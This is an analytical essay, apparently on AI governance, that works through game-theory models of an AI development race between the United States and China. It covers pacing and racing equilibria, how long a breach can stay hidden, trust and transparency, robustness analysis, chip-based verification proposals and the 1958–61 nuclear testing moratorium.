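A higher cutoff decides whether racing can last. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and its rival races no matter what. If the leader paces while the rival catches up, its own progress raises its profit at αg = 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at β = 1. Its profit is flat, and a flat profit is worth 1/3 per unit. Racing is worth less than that when

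λ > (1 − g)α

which is 1.0 in the example. Above this cutoff, a leader would slow down even alone, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | 0.333 | racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.333 | racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | 0.333 | pacing only |

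Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a leader that is on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. The rival needs 0.2 units of time, or two years, to catch up. If the leader paces until then and both firms race afterwards, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, so it does not slow down against a rival that always races.

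If the rival instead began pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370. A leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to do this. As in the repeated game, there are two equilibria, and which one occurs depends on expectations, so this model does not solve the problem of equilibrium selection either.

The middle region between the two cutoffs has width (1 − g)β, so it widens as a rival's progress does more harm and vanishes if it does none. For two states that care mostly about relative power, β would be close to α. Raising β from 1 to 1.9 moves the cutoffs to 0.05 and 1.0. Pacing is then possible at almost any level of risk, but racing also remains possible until the risk is very high.

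In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up because that is in its interest. This deters its rival from breaking away, so no threat of permanent punishment is needed. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies with memory. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing from the safety threshold is still sustainable only if it beats racing, in which case a grim trigger sustains it. Memory does allow other bargains. For example, when r + λ is below α, both firms can do better by taking turns to develop than by pacing.

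### Starting too far ahead of safety

The firms' starting point also matters. Suppose two tied firms are already above the safety threshold and the hazard there is a constant 0.9. If both pause until safety catches up after a wait w, and then pace, each gets

1/3.9 + e^(−3.9w) × (0.4 − 1/3.9)

because profits stay flat during the pause while the danger continues. That equals the 0.345 from racing when w is about 0.124, or 15 months. If safety needs longer than that, both firms race on, even though each would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

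Two firms that raced from the safety threshold would, within 15 months, be too far ahead of it for an agreement to be possible. Slow negotiations could therefore use up the time available to reach one. The repeated game has no such deadline, because its two governments can always restart negotiations from the same position.

### Risk, patience and safety research

A higher hazard favours pacing. Patience does too, but only if the hazard rises as the race goes on. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the safety threshold. If the discount rate r falls from 3 to 1.5, the firms give more weight to the dangerous later years of the race, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.26, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

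With a constant hazard, patience has no effect on either cutoff because each firm sees the other's speed immediately. The response lag is therefore zero, and no firm can enjoy a temporary prize before its rival reacts. The same reasoning applies to the repeated game, where a zero response lag would make δ equal to 1 however impatient the governments were.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive, but it also lets firms grow faster while pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large. With a constant hazard of 0.45, racing is the only equilibrium at g = 0.5, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is the only equilibrium. A government can fund safety research without waiting for its rival, provided that the results help both countries.

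If the hazard rises by only 3 per unit of distance from the threshold, permanent racing is still an equilibrium at every safety speed below the firms' maximum.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag L before a firm's new models become public and start to earn profits and create danger. With this lag, a firm that abandons pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. The lead is (1 − g)L in capability, and because both firms have the same top speed, it lasts as long as both race.

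Under a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L)

against 0.4 for pacing. The two are equal at L = 0.61, or about six years, so pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. A firm that cheated for the whole six years would then earn about 36% more than it would in a level race.

| Constant hazard (per ten years) | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
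|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 10.5 months |
| 0.7 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

The longest tolerable lag is thus very sensitive to the hazard, which nobody knows. Once there is a lag, the firms' patience also matters. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag would rise from six years to nearly ten if the firms discounted by 20% a year instead of 30%, and would fall to three and a half years if they discounted by 50%. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from invented growth rates and an arbitrary unit of time.

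Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal models. For this to work between two states, the evaluator would also have to report to the other government, which METR does not do in its work at Anthropic.

### When stopping is final

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms cannot pause and resume. The paper starts from an exchange at Davos in January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

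The two firms advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is irreversible. The danger now comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition cannot push the frontier beyond a definite point. A firm that expects its rival to stand still continues only while doing so raises its profit at a proportional rate above the hazard rate, the rate at which it risks losing everything. With the profit formula from the other paper, the firm stops when the hazard rate reaches α. Two racing firms never go further, because either can stop there knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to continue alone. With other versions of the profit formula, firms may stop somewhat earlier, but never before a monopolist would.

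This changes if news of a stop arrives after a random lag. The firm that stops first stands still while its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. If time is measured in years, that hazard is a 63% chance of disaster in each year of development. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the other firm never does is worth 0.74. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average lag is longer than 15 years, so it is not an equilibrium when news arrives reasonably quickly.

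### How trust and transparency interact

That last result depends on each firm knowing that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that would never stop, and measure trust as the probability that the rival is rational.

Their results divide trust into three zones, with boundaries at about 9% and 17% when the average lag is two years. Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium, and the chance shrinks rapidly as trust grows.

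At some levels of trust, faster news that a rival has stopped at first makes it harder for firms to stop. Rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm that has agreed to a joint date more reason to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table gives each option's value when trust is about 8%.

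| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until there is proof | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped races for too long to benefit from waiting, so the firms can keep to an agreed stopping date. With a one-year lag, waiting for proof is better than stopping on the agreed date, so the agreement fails. The firms then race, because stopping first is still worse than racing. With a six-month lag, stopping first is better than racing forever, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In this example, transparency does harm when the average lag is between about 0.56 and 2.3 years.

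Two governments that agreed on partial inspections might therefore be worse off than with no inspections or thorough ones. But this can happen only in a narrow range of trust, from about 7% to 12% in the example. Above that range, better information moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the safest one.

The trust requirements are low because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, racing forever would remain an equilibrium at a two-year lag until trust reached about 38%. The two zones with stopping would also merge into one, and no level of trust would allow both outcomes.

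Irreversibility is a strong assumption for governments. A state could bind itself by dismantling data centres, but a later president could revoke an order to stop training. If stopping can be undone, learning that a rival has stopped is less informative, and a rational government would want to keep monitoring its rival even after stopping itself.

### When repetition or danger does not help

Root's analysis for RAND seems to contradict the usual view that repetition favours cooperation. Root starts with a one-round game of mutual sabotage, then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

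Repetition alone cannot make competition worse in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. Racing or sabotaging forever is already the worst equilibrium for both sides, so repetition can only add better ones. For competition to get worse, something else must change between rounds. A weapon that settled the contest would be enough if racing raised a government's chance of getting it first. A lasting lead would also be enough, as with b = 2 in the extended base example.

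Root adds the accumulating dangers that could make cooperation possible, such as misuse of AI or misaligned systems, only in the final version. The results follow the same order as in the extended base example, where the lasting lead ends restraint and the shared danger then restores it.

In another model, however, the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a government should race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, the threat of retaliation protects a government that waits, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason both sides have to wait. In the model's AGI race, the first country to get AGI dominates the other completely, and waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe then counts equally against both choices and cancels out. A government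 that expects a 15% chance of catastrophe whether it races or waits has no safety reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

The two approaches differ on whether holding back makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the danger depends on the frontier, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger for a while. A firm that is level with a racing rival does not reduce it by pausing, because the rival advances the frontier anyway. The American government could therefore see some value in slowing alone if it believes it is ahead, but would see none if it believes China is level. Graylin estimates that the United States leads by two or three months, which is close to level.

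### What these models still assume

Fudenberg and Koh describe their players as profit-maximising firms and mention only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* contains a similar remark. Applying results about two firms to two states requires several assumptions.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Governments should also care about the people it would harm, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took such losses into account would find pacing easier. On the other hand, a lead in the model brings higher profits for as long as it lasts but never gives one firm the power to shut the other down, whereas many of the people urging Washington to race expect a lead to bring that power.

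The firms also have the same top speed, so no firm can overtake a leader that keeps racing. In reality, rivals can catch up by copying ideas, buying chips and downloading published models. If a cheater's lead shrinks after its rival finds out, cheating is worth less than in the lag calculation, and pacing can survive longer lags than the table suggests. American limits on chip sales work in the opposite direction by reducing China's top speed.

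The assumption that both firms have the same profit formula is less of a problem. Fudenberg and Koh's result on grim trigger allows the formulas to differ, and it requires pacing to beat racing for each firm separately. Suppose one government has α = 2 and the other has α = 2.6, with everything else as in the example and a constant hazard of 0.7. The first government prefers mutual pacing, which gives it 0.400 against 0.370 for mutual racing. The second prefers mutual racing, which gives it 0.476 against 0.455 for mutual pacing, so pacing fails because of the second government alone.

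The safety threshold moves at the same speed, g, whether the firms race or pause. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest models, g would fall when development slowed, and pacing would bring less growth. If developers moved staff from building models to safety work, g would rise. Waiting may also be useful because it gives the firms time to learn about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh mention a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which two sides race to deploy a risky technology and can learn more by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's own models, waiting has no such benefit because both firms already know the hazard exactly.

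This last assumption matters most for Washington and Beijing. In the model, both firms can see how far the frontier is above the safety threshold, but governments have no agreed way to measure the frontier or the threshold. In the worked example with a constant hazard, mutual pacing requires both players to estimate the hazard at 5% a year or more. A government that estimates it at 9% values mutual racing at 0.345 and wants to pace, while one that estimates it at 4% values mutual racing at 0.417 and does not. These two governments could therefore end up racing even if they agreed on everything else and could monitor each other perfectly.

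## Which conclusions hold whichever model is used

Every model of the rivalry assumes something doubtful. The repeated game assumes that payoffs stay fixed, and the games with accumulating capability assume that both players can see exactly how dangerous the technology is. An adviser cannot wait for a model without such faults, but can check which advice stays the same when the doubtful assumptions change. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis.

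### Agreement among false models

The idea goes back to Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins thought that a faithful model of a living population might need a hundred equations, and that some of its quantities would each take a lifetime to measure. Because a modeller cannot have generality, realism and precision all at once, he gave up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so his conclusions were comparisons and not numbers. To find out whether a conclusion depended on a particular simplification, he studied the same problem with several models that simplified it differently, and he trusted the conclusion if they agreed.

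One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. It follows from a model with two habitats, one with a continuous range of habitats, and one that tracks a single gene with two variants. Levins also gives a claim that fails, that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. This follows from the standard equation for population growth and from a model of many predators and prey. But in both, a higher growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody intended. Adding outside predators to the standard equation can reverse the result.

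Michael Weisberg, a philosopher who defended Levins in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), breaks the procedure into steps. A modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the common structure that produces it, and checks whether the world has that structure. The modeller can then conclude that if the structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows.

Orzack and Sober (1993) make the main criticism in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence, since they may agree only because they share a false assumption, as happened with the claim about fast growth. Levins's defenders concede part of the point. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins never offered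 a method that guarantees true results, and *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) claims only that robustness comes close to confirmation.

The criticism applies fully to AI. Nearly all formal models of the race assume two players, each with one set of preferences and certain of the payoffs, so the number of models that support fast detection is weak evidence for it. A better test is to drop the assumptions the models share and see whether the conclusion still holds. Each of the four objections challenges a shared assumption, and the table applies the objections to five pieces of advice.

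| Advice | States are not single players | Payoffs and patience are unknown | Many equilibria exist | AI's path is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and answer breaches fast | Holds if accidents are excused | Direction holds, numbers do not | Holds, except in a narrow range of trust | Fails if a breach can win outright before the answer |
| Take small, reversible steps | Holds | Holds | Holds, and makes testing the rival cheaper | Fails if cheating leaves too large a lead |
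| Agree beforehand what counts as a breach | Holds, and matters more | Holds | Holds | Holds if the two sides keep revising the line |
| Answer in proportion, then forgive | Holds, and matters more | Fails if the punishment is too mild | Holds | Fails after a decisive breach |
| Rely on shared danger | Fails if the people who decide do not believe in it | Fails if only one side believes in it | Holds, but racing may remain possible | Fails if holding back does not reduce the danger |

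### How slow a response can be

Fast detection and response has the widest support. Let ρ be the combined yearly rate of discounting and of the arrangement ending for outside reasons. With a response lag of L years, a payoff one lag ahead counts e^(−ρL) against the same payoff now, so grim trigger sustains restraint if

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Taking logarithms and dividing by −ρ, which reverses the inequality, gives the longest tolerable lag:

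L ≤ (1/ρ) ln[(T − P) / (T − R)]

A ρ of 0.5 is not extreme. Converted to continuous rates, a 5% time preference, a 20% yearly chance that AI settles the contest, and the earlier example's 23% yearly chance that an accident or a new leader ends the arrangement add up to about 0.54. At a ρ of 0.5, the longest lag in the base example is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. It falls to 2 × ln(8/6), or about seven months, if T is 9, and to under three months if T is 20.

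The numerical results depend on guessed inputs, but the direction of the effects does not. For any payoffs with T above R and R above P, a shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain, and if ρ rises, the lag must be shorter to sustain it. If T is below R, the lag does not matter, and monitoring does not weaken the incentive to hold back.

Better monitoring also reveals accidental breaches that used to go unnoticed, which neither government ordered. If this raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.55, the longest tolerable lag with T at 9 falls from 6.9 months to 6.3. Monitoring that cuts the lag from a year to three months is still well worth having, although the two governments would gain more from it if they excused accidents.

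The lag includes the time a government needs to respond, so inspectors who discover a secret training run on the first day achieve little if the other country needs a year to restart its own programme. If a few months of cheating could win the contest for good, detection helps only if the response comes before then.

Fudenberg and Koh found the one clear exception to the conclusion that faster news supports restraint. Within a narrow range of trust, somewhat faster news can break up an agreement to stop together. Stopping is final in their game, so this result may not carry over to a pause that either government can end.

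### Small steps and lasting leads

Dividing a limit into small pieces does not lower the critical discount factor. If a limit covers a tenth of AI development, a country that cheats in the base example gains 0.2 once and loses 0.2 in every later period. The gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion, so the critical discount factor stays at 0.5.

Small steps do make it cheaper to find out whether the rival will hold back. Suppose that the rival follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise races forever. The two governments try a limit on a share s of development for one period, and move to full restraint if both comply. Compared with mutual racing, complying earns 2s now and 2δ / (1 − δ) later if the rival complies, and loses s if it does not. Cheating earns 4s if the rival complies and nothing otherwise. Complying is therefore at least as good if

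q ≥ s / [2δ / (1 − δ) − s]

At a δ of 0.55, where restraint is possible but fragile, a government has to be 69% sure of its rival before it tries full restraint at once, 26% sure before it tries a limit on half of development, and 4% sure before it tries a limit on a tenth.

The trial exposes a rival that always races, but a rival that plans to cheat later can pass it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study an extreme version of this problem. They use "restraint" differently, to mean an American decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. An aggressive government could promise this, wait until it had the power and then break its word. Sanctions that look heavy today could seem trivial next to what it would gain, and a government with peaceful intentions might lose them once it dominated. They add that states hold each other to account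 through repeated dealings, which requires that the injured state have later chances to act. They therefore also consider measures that would make overpowering a rival difficult or impossible, so that less depends on the promise.

A step is small enough only if a breach gives little lasting advantage. In the version of the base example where a government that cheats keeps a lead worth b per period, no discount factor below 1 can sustain restraint once b reaches R − P. For restraint to hold, the lead a government could build during one response lag must therefore be worth less to it, per period, than the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. Nobody can measure either quantity, but negotiators can compare how much lasting advantage a breach of different limits would give. A government that breaks a rule on testing before release can still run the tests later, but one that secretly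 trains a stronger model keeps what its engineers learned, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume after stopping, the threat to resume might persuade both to stop earlier. But it could also sustain a race beyond the point at which both would have stopped for good.

### Saying in advance what a breach is

Punishing a breach requires both governments to recognise it. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that one government sees cheating where the other sees permitted work, and that the resulting quarrel ends the arrangement. This adds about 0.1 to ρ and, with T at 9, shortens the longest tolerable lag from 6.9 months to 5.7. A written definition of cheating cannot prevent all such quarrels, but preventing a few would justify the effort, whatever the payoffs are.

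The definition matters more when companies build the technology, because it can specify what a government owes its rival after a company breaks the limit. The government might have to report the breach within a fixed number of days and shut the project down. Doing both would show that it wanted the arrangement to continue.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could prove to a rival what the chip had computed or block forbidden work. A government could evade this system by claiming that some chips had gone missing in transit. Whether the chips were really lost is an ambiguity worth settling early. Aarne and Petrie propose making chips depend on a licence that the authorities can refuse to renew. A government that had really lost its chips would lose nothing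 more by letting the licences lapse.

Some models do not need the concept of a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each firm responds to the size of the lead, regardless of who created it. But the firms must agree on how to measure the lead, so the advice still applies in a slightly different form.

Definitions also go out of date. A limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to do more with the same amount, so Aarne and Petrie recommend that the parties monitor and renegotiate their thresholds. A precise limit also gives each side a reason to work right up to it.

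### Forgiving accidents without inviting breaches

Grim trigger is an expensive way to deal with accidents. Suppose that δ is 0.9 a year and that there is a 10% yearly chance of an unordered breach, after which both governments race for n years and then return to restraint. Let V be the value of restraint and W the value at the start of a punishment:

V = R + δ[(1 − ε)V + εW]

where ε is 0.1. A government that cheats on purpose gets T + δW, so the punishment deters it if

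δ(1 − ε)(V − W) ≥ T − R

| T | Shortest punishment that deters | Value of restraint with that punishment | Value under grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 27.1 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 8 years | 23.2 | 20.5 |

Permanent racing is worth 10 and restraint without accidents is worth 30. Forgiveness therefore recovers much of the value lost under grim trigger, at either value of T. Matching the punishment to the size of the breach also helps. In the base example, one year of punishment is enough to deter a breach that gains the cheat 1 instead of 2.

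The length of punishment needed depends on the payoffs the model assumes. Two governments that assumed T, the payoff from cheating, was 5 and agreed on a two-year punishment would invite cheating if T were 9. If they agreed on eight years and T was 5, they would lose six more years of restraint than necessary after every accident. The advice to forgive holds only if the punishment is long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and nobody knows how long that is. Deterring a government biased towards the present takes a longer punishment.

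Forgiveness is harder when a lead lasts, because a country that cheats and then returns to restraint keeps what it gained. Its rival would want to catch up first. This happens without formal punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where a leader close enough to the safety threshold slows down until the follower catches up. Trust takes longer to restore. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data centre would leave the rival wondering how many others there were, and suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. None of these responses works if the breach has already decided the contest.

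### When shared danger helps

People who want the two countries to hold back often rely on the danger to make them do so. This works only if each government thinks holding back reduces the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh sketch a variant of their stopping game in which a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development ends. Let λ be the yearly rate at which disaster arrives, λ′ the amount by which another year of development raises that rate, and r the discount rate. Two firms that are level stop when a year of development raises profits at a rate no higher than

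λ′ / (r + λ)

If r is 0.1, λ is 0.05 and λ′ is 0.1, the expression equals 0.67, and firms whose profits grow by 0.5 a year stop. Adding 0.15 to the danger at every stage lowers the expression to 0.33, and the same firms continue because they have less of a future left to protect. A severe but constant danger cannot stop them. An official who is convinced that disaster is likely whatever anyone does may therefore see less reason to hold back than one who thinks the next generation of models will make things worse.

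Fear on only one side can undermine restraint. If the United States became so afraid of its own laboratories that it would hold back even while China raced, its threat to race after a Chinese breach would no longer be believable. If China did not share that fear and still valued racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 3, it would race.

Each government also needs to know that the other is afraid, which is hard because either could exaggerate its fear to slow the other down. The fear has to affect the people who control development, since worried scientists and voters do not change a president's payoffs until the president listens to them or needs their support. Even then, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium unless the danger is so great that each side would hold back even if the other did not.

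### Judging an agreement by what the first cheat gains

Aarne and Petrie turn several of these lessons into a test for comparing agreements. They ask under which agreement defecting first would least increase a side's chance of winning the race.

In their model, an agreement holds until one side breaks it, and a race then produces a winner or a catastrophe. Mutual restraint is worth 1, winning is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the first defector wins if it does not. Defecting is worse than staying in the agreement if

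U(1 − d)w < 1

With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, the agreement is stable if w is below 0.74. If U is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, though a d of 0.33 would bring it back up to about 0.75. If d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5, even a certain victory would not justify defecting. (The printed version of this condition is 1/U, a slip that would make it two thirds.)

This model is quite different from the repeated game, since it has no later rounds and no discount factor. Yet fast detection helps in this model too, because it keeps w close to one half. Levins was looking for this kind of agreement between models. But Orzack and Sober's criticism still applies, because both models assume two unitary players and an arrangement that collapses after any detected breach. Aarne and Petrie say their conclusions would probably hold under more realistic assumptions, but they do not test this.

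One such test is easy to do. They admit that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the condition becomes

(1 − d)[Uw + 0.3(1 − w)] < 1

and the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.68. The advice to detect defection quickly survives, but the number does not.

Aarne and Petrie apply their test to two kinds of agreement. One would use the processors only to verify what each side's chips had done. The other would make the chips refuse forbidden work until the participating states jointly approved new rules. These locks make cheating harder, but a government that secretly bypassed them could build a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be locked and the rival might need a long time to respond. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the verification agreement would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating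 could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present. However, the collapse of a verification agreement could be more dangerous, because both sides would own large numbers of unrestricted chips.

The same condition shows when a country that is ahead would join. If it expects to win a race with 80% probability and U is 1.5, it joins only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. Below that, its rival would have to offer concessions to get it to join.

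A small gain for the first defector cannot be the only measure of a good agreement, because a government would also gain almost nothing by breaking a treaty that banned nothing important. This measure is useful for comparing agreements that would reduce the danger by about the same amount.

### The nuclear testing moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something like this with nuclear weapons. Talks on a test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and each country said it would stop testing if the others did. They signed no treaty and had no inspectors.

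The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. President Eisenhower announced that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue to hold back for the time being. A grim trigger strategy would have ended the moratorium in its first week, but it lasted almost three years because Eisenhower did not retaliate.

The nuclear testing moratorium had no agreed definition of a breach. France, an American ally that had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials complained that the West was benefiting. Scientists at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, and the American government alone decided that these were not tests. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower had also declared the United States free to resume testing,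 promising only to give notice first. By 1961 the two sides could have disagreed about what each was still obliged to do.

On 30 August 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. By early November it had exploded more than fifty, including the largest ever. In July, Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had argued against resuming tests, and Nikita Khrushchev had rebuked him for meddling in politics.

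The United States knew about the breach at once and tested underground within about two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had. President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months. The delay between detection and atmospheric testing fits the advice to count both detection time and response time in the lag. It doesn't show that a faster response would have deterred Khrushchev, who may have wanted a show of strength over Berlin regardless. The lag formula can't settle this either. With ρ at 0.5, eight months is short enough to deter if T is 5 and slightly too long if T is 9, so a historian could pick a value of T to explain either outcome.

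No single Soviet test was decisive, so the two countries could try again. In 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. When some later underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, Washington and Moscow complained to each other but did not abandon the treaty. Public fear of fallout helped bring about the treaty, but it had not prevented the tests of 1961.

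The case is better evidence for small steps, clear definitions and forgiveness than for relying on shared danger. It is only one case, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is much easier to detect than an AI training run.

### Inferences that fail

Some popular conclusions depend on assumptions that the objections reject. The weakest are numerical limits offered as policy advice, such as a longest tolerable lag. Officials can use such a figure to see which assumptions matter, but negotiators should not write it into a treaty.

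The claim that tit for tat is best generalises from tournaments with particular entrants. In the base example, if both governments follow tit for tat and an American company accidentally breaks the limit, China races in the next period while the United States holds back, then they swap roles and keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 a period instead of 3. If another accident makes the government whose turn it is to hold back race instead, both race, and each then copies the other's racing forever. Accidents of this kind push the two countries only towards racing, and tit for tat cannot return them to mutual restraint.

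A long rivalry can make cooperation a reasonable outcome, but not the only reasonable one. Even that possibility can disappear if the temptation payoff T grows without limit or if a breach would be decisive. American and Soviet leaders in 1961 had good reason to expect many more years of rivalry, but the moratorium on nuclear testing still ended that year.

Racing does not show that a government is impatient, because a patient government may also race if it expects its rival to race, cannot make its companies obey, or doesn't believe in the danger. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Inspections could reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat, but they would not help one that cannot control its own laboratories.
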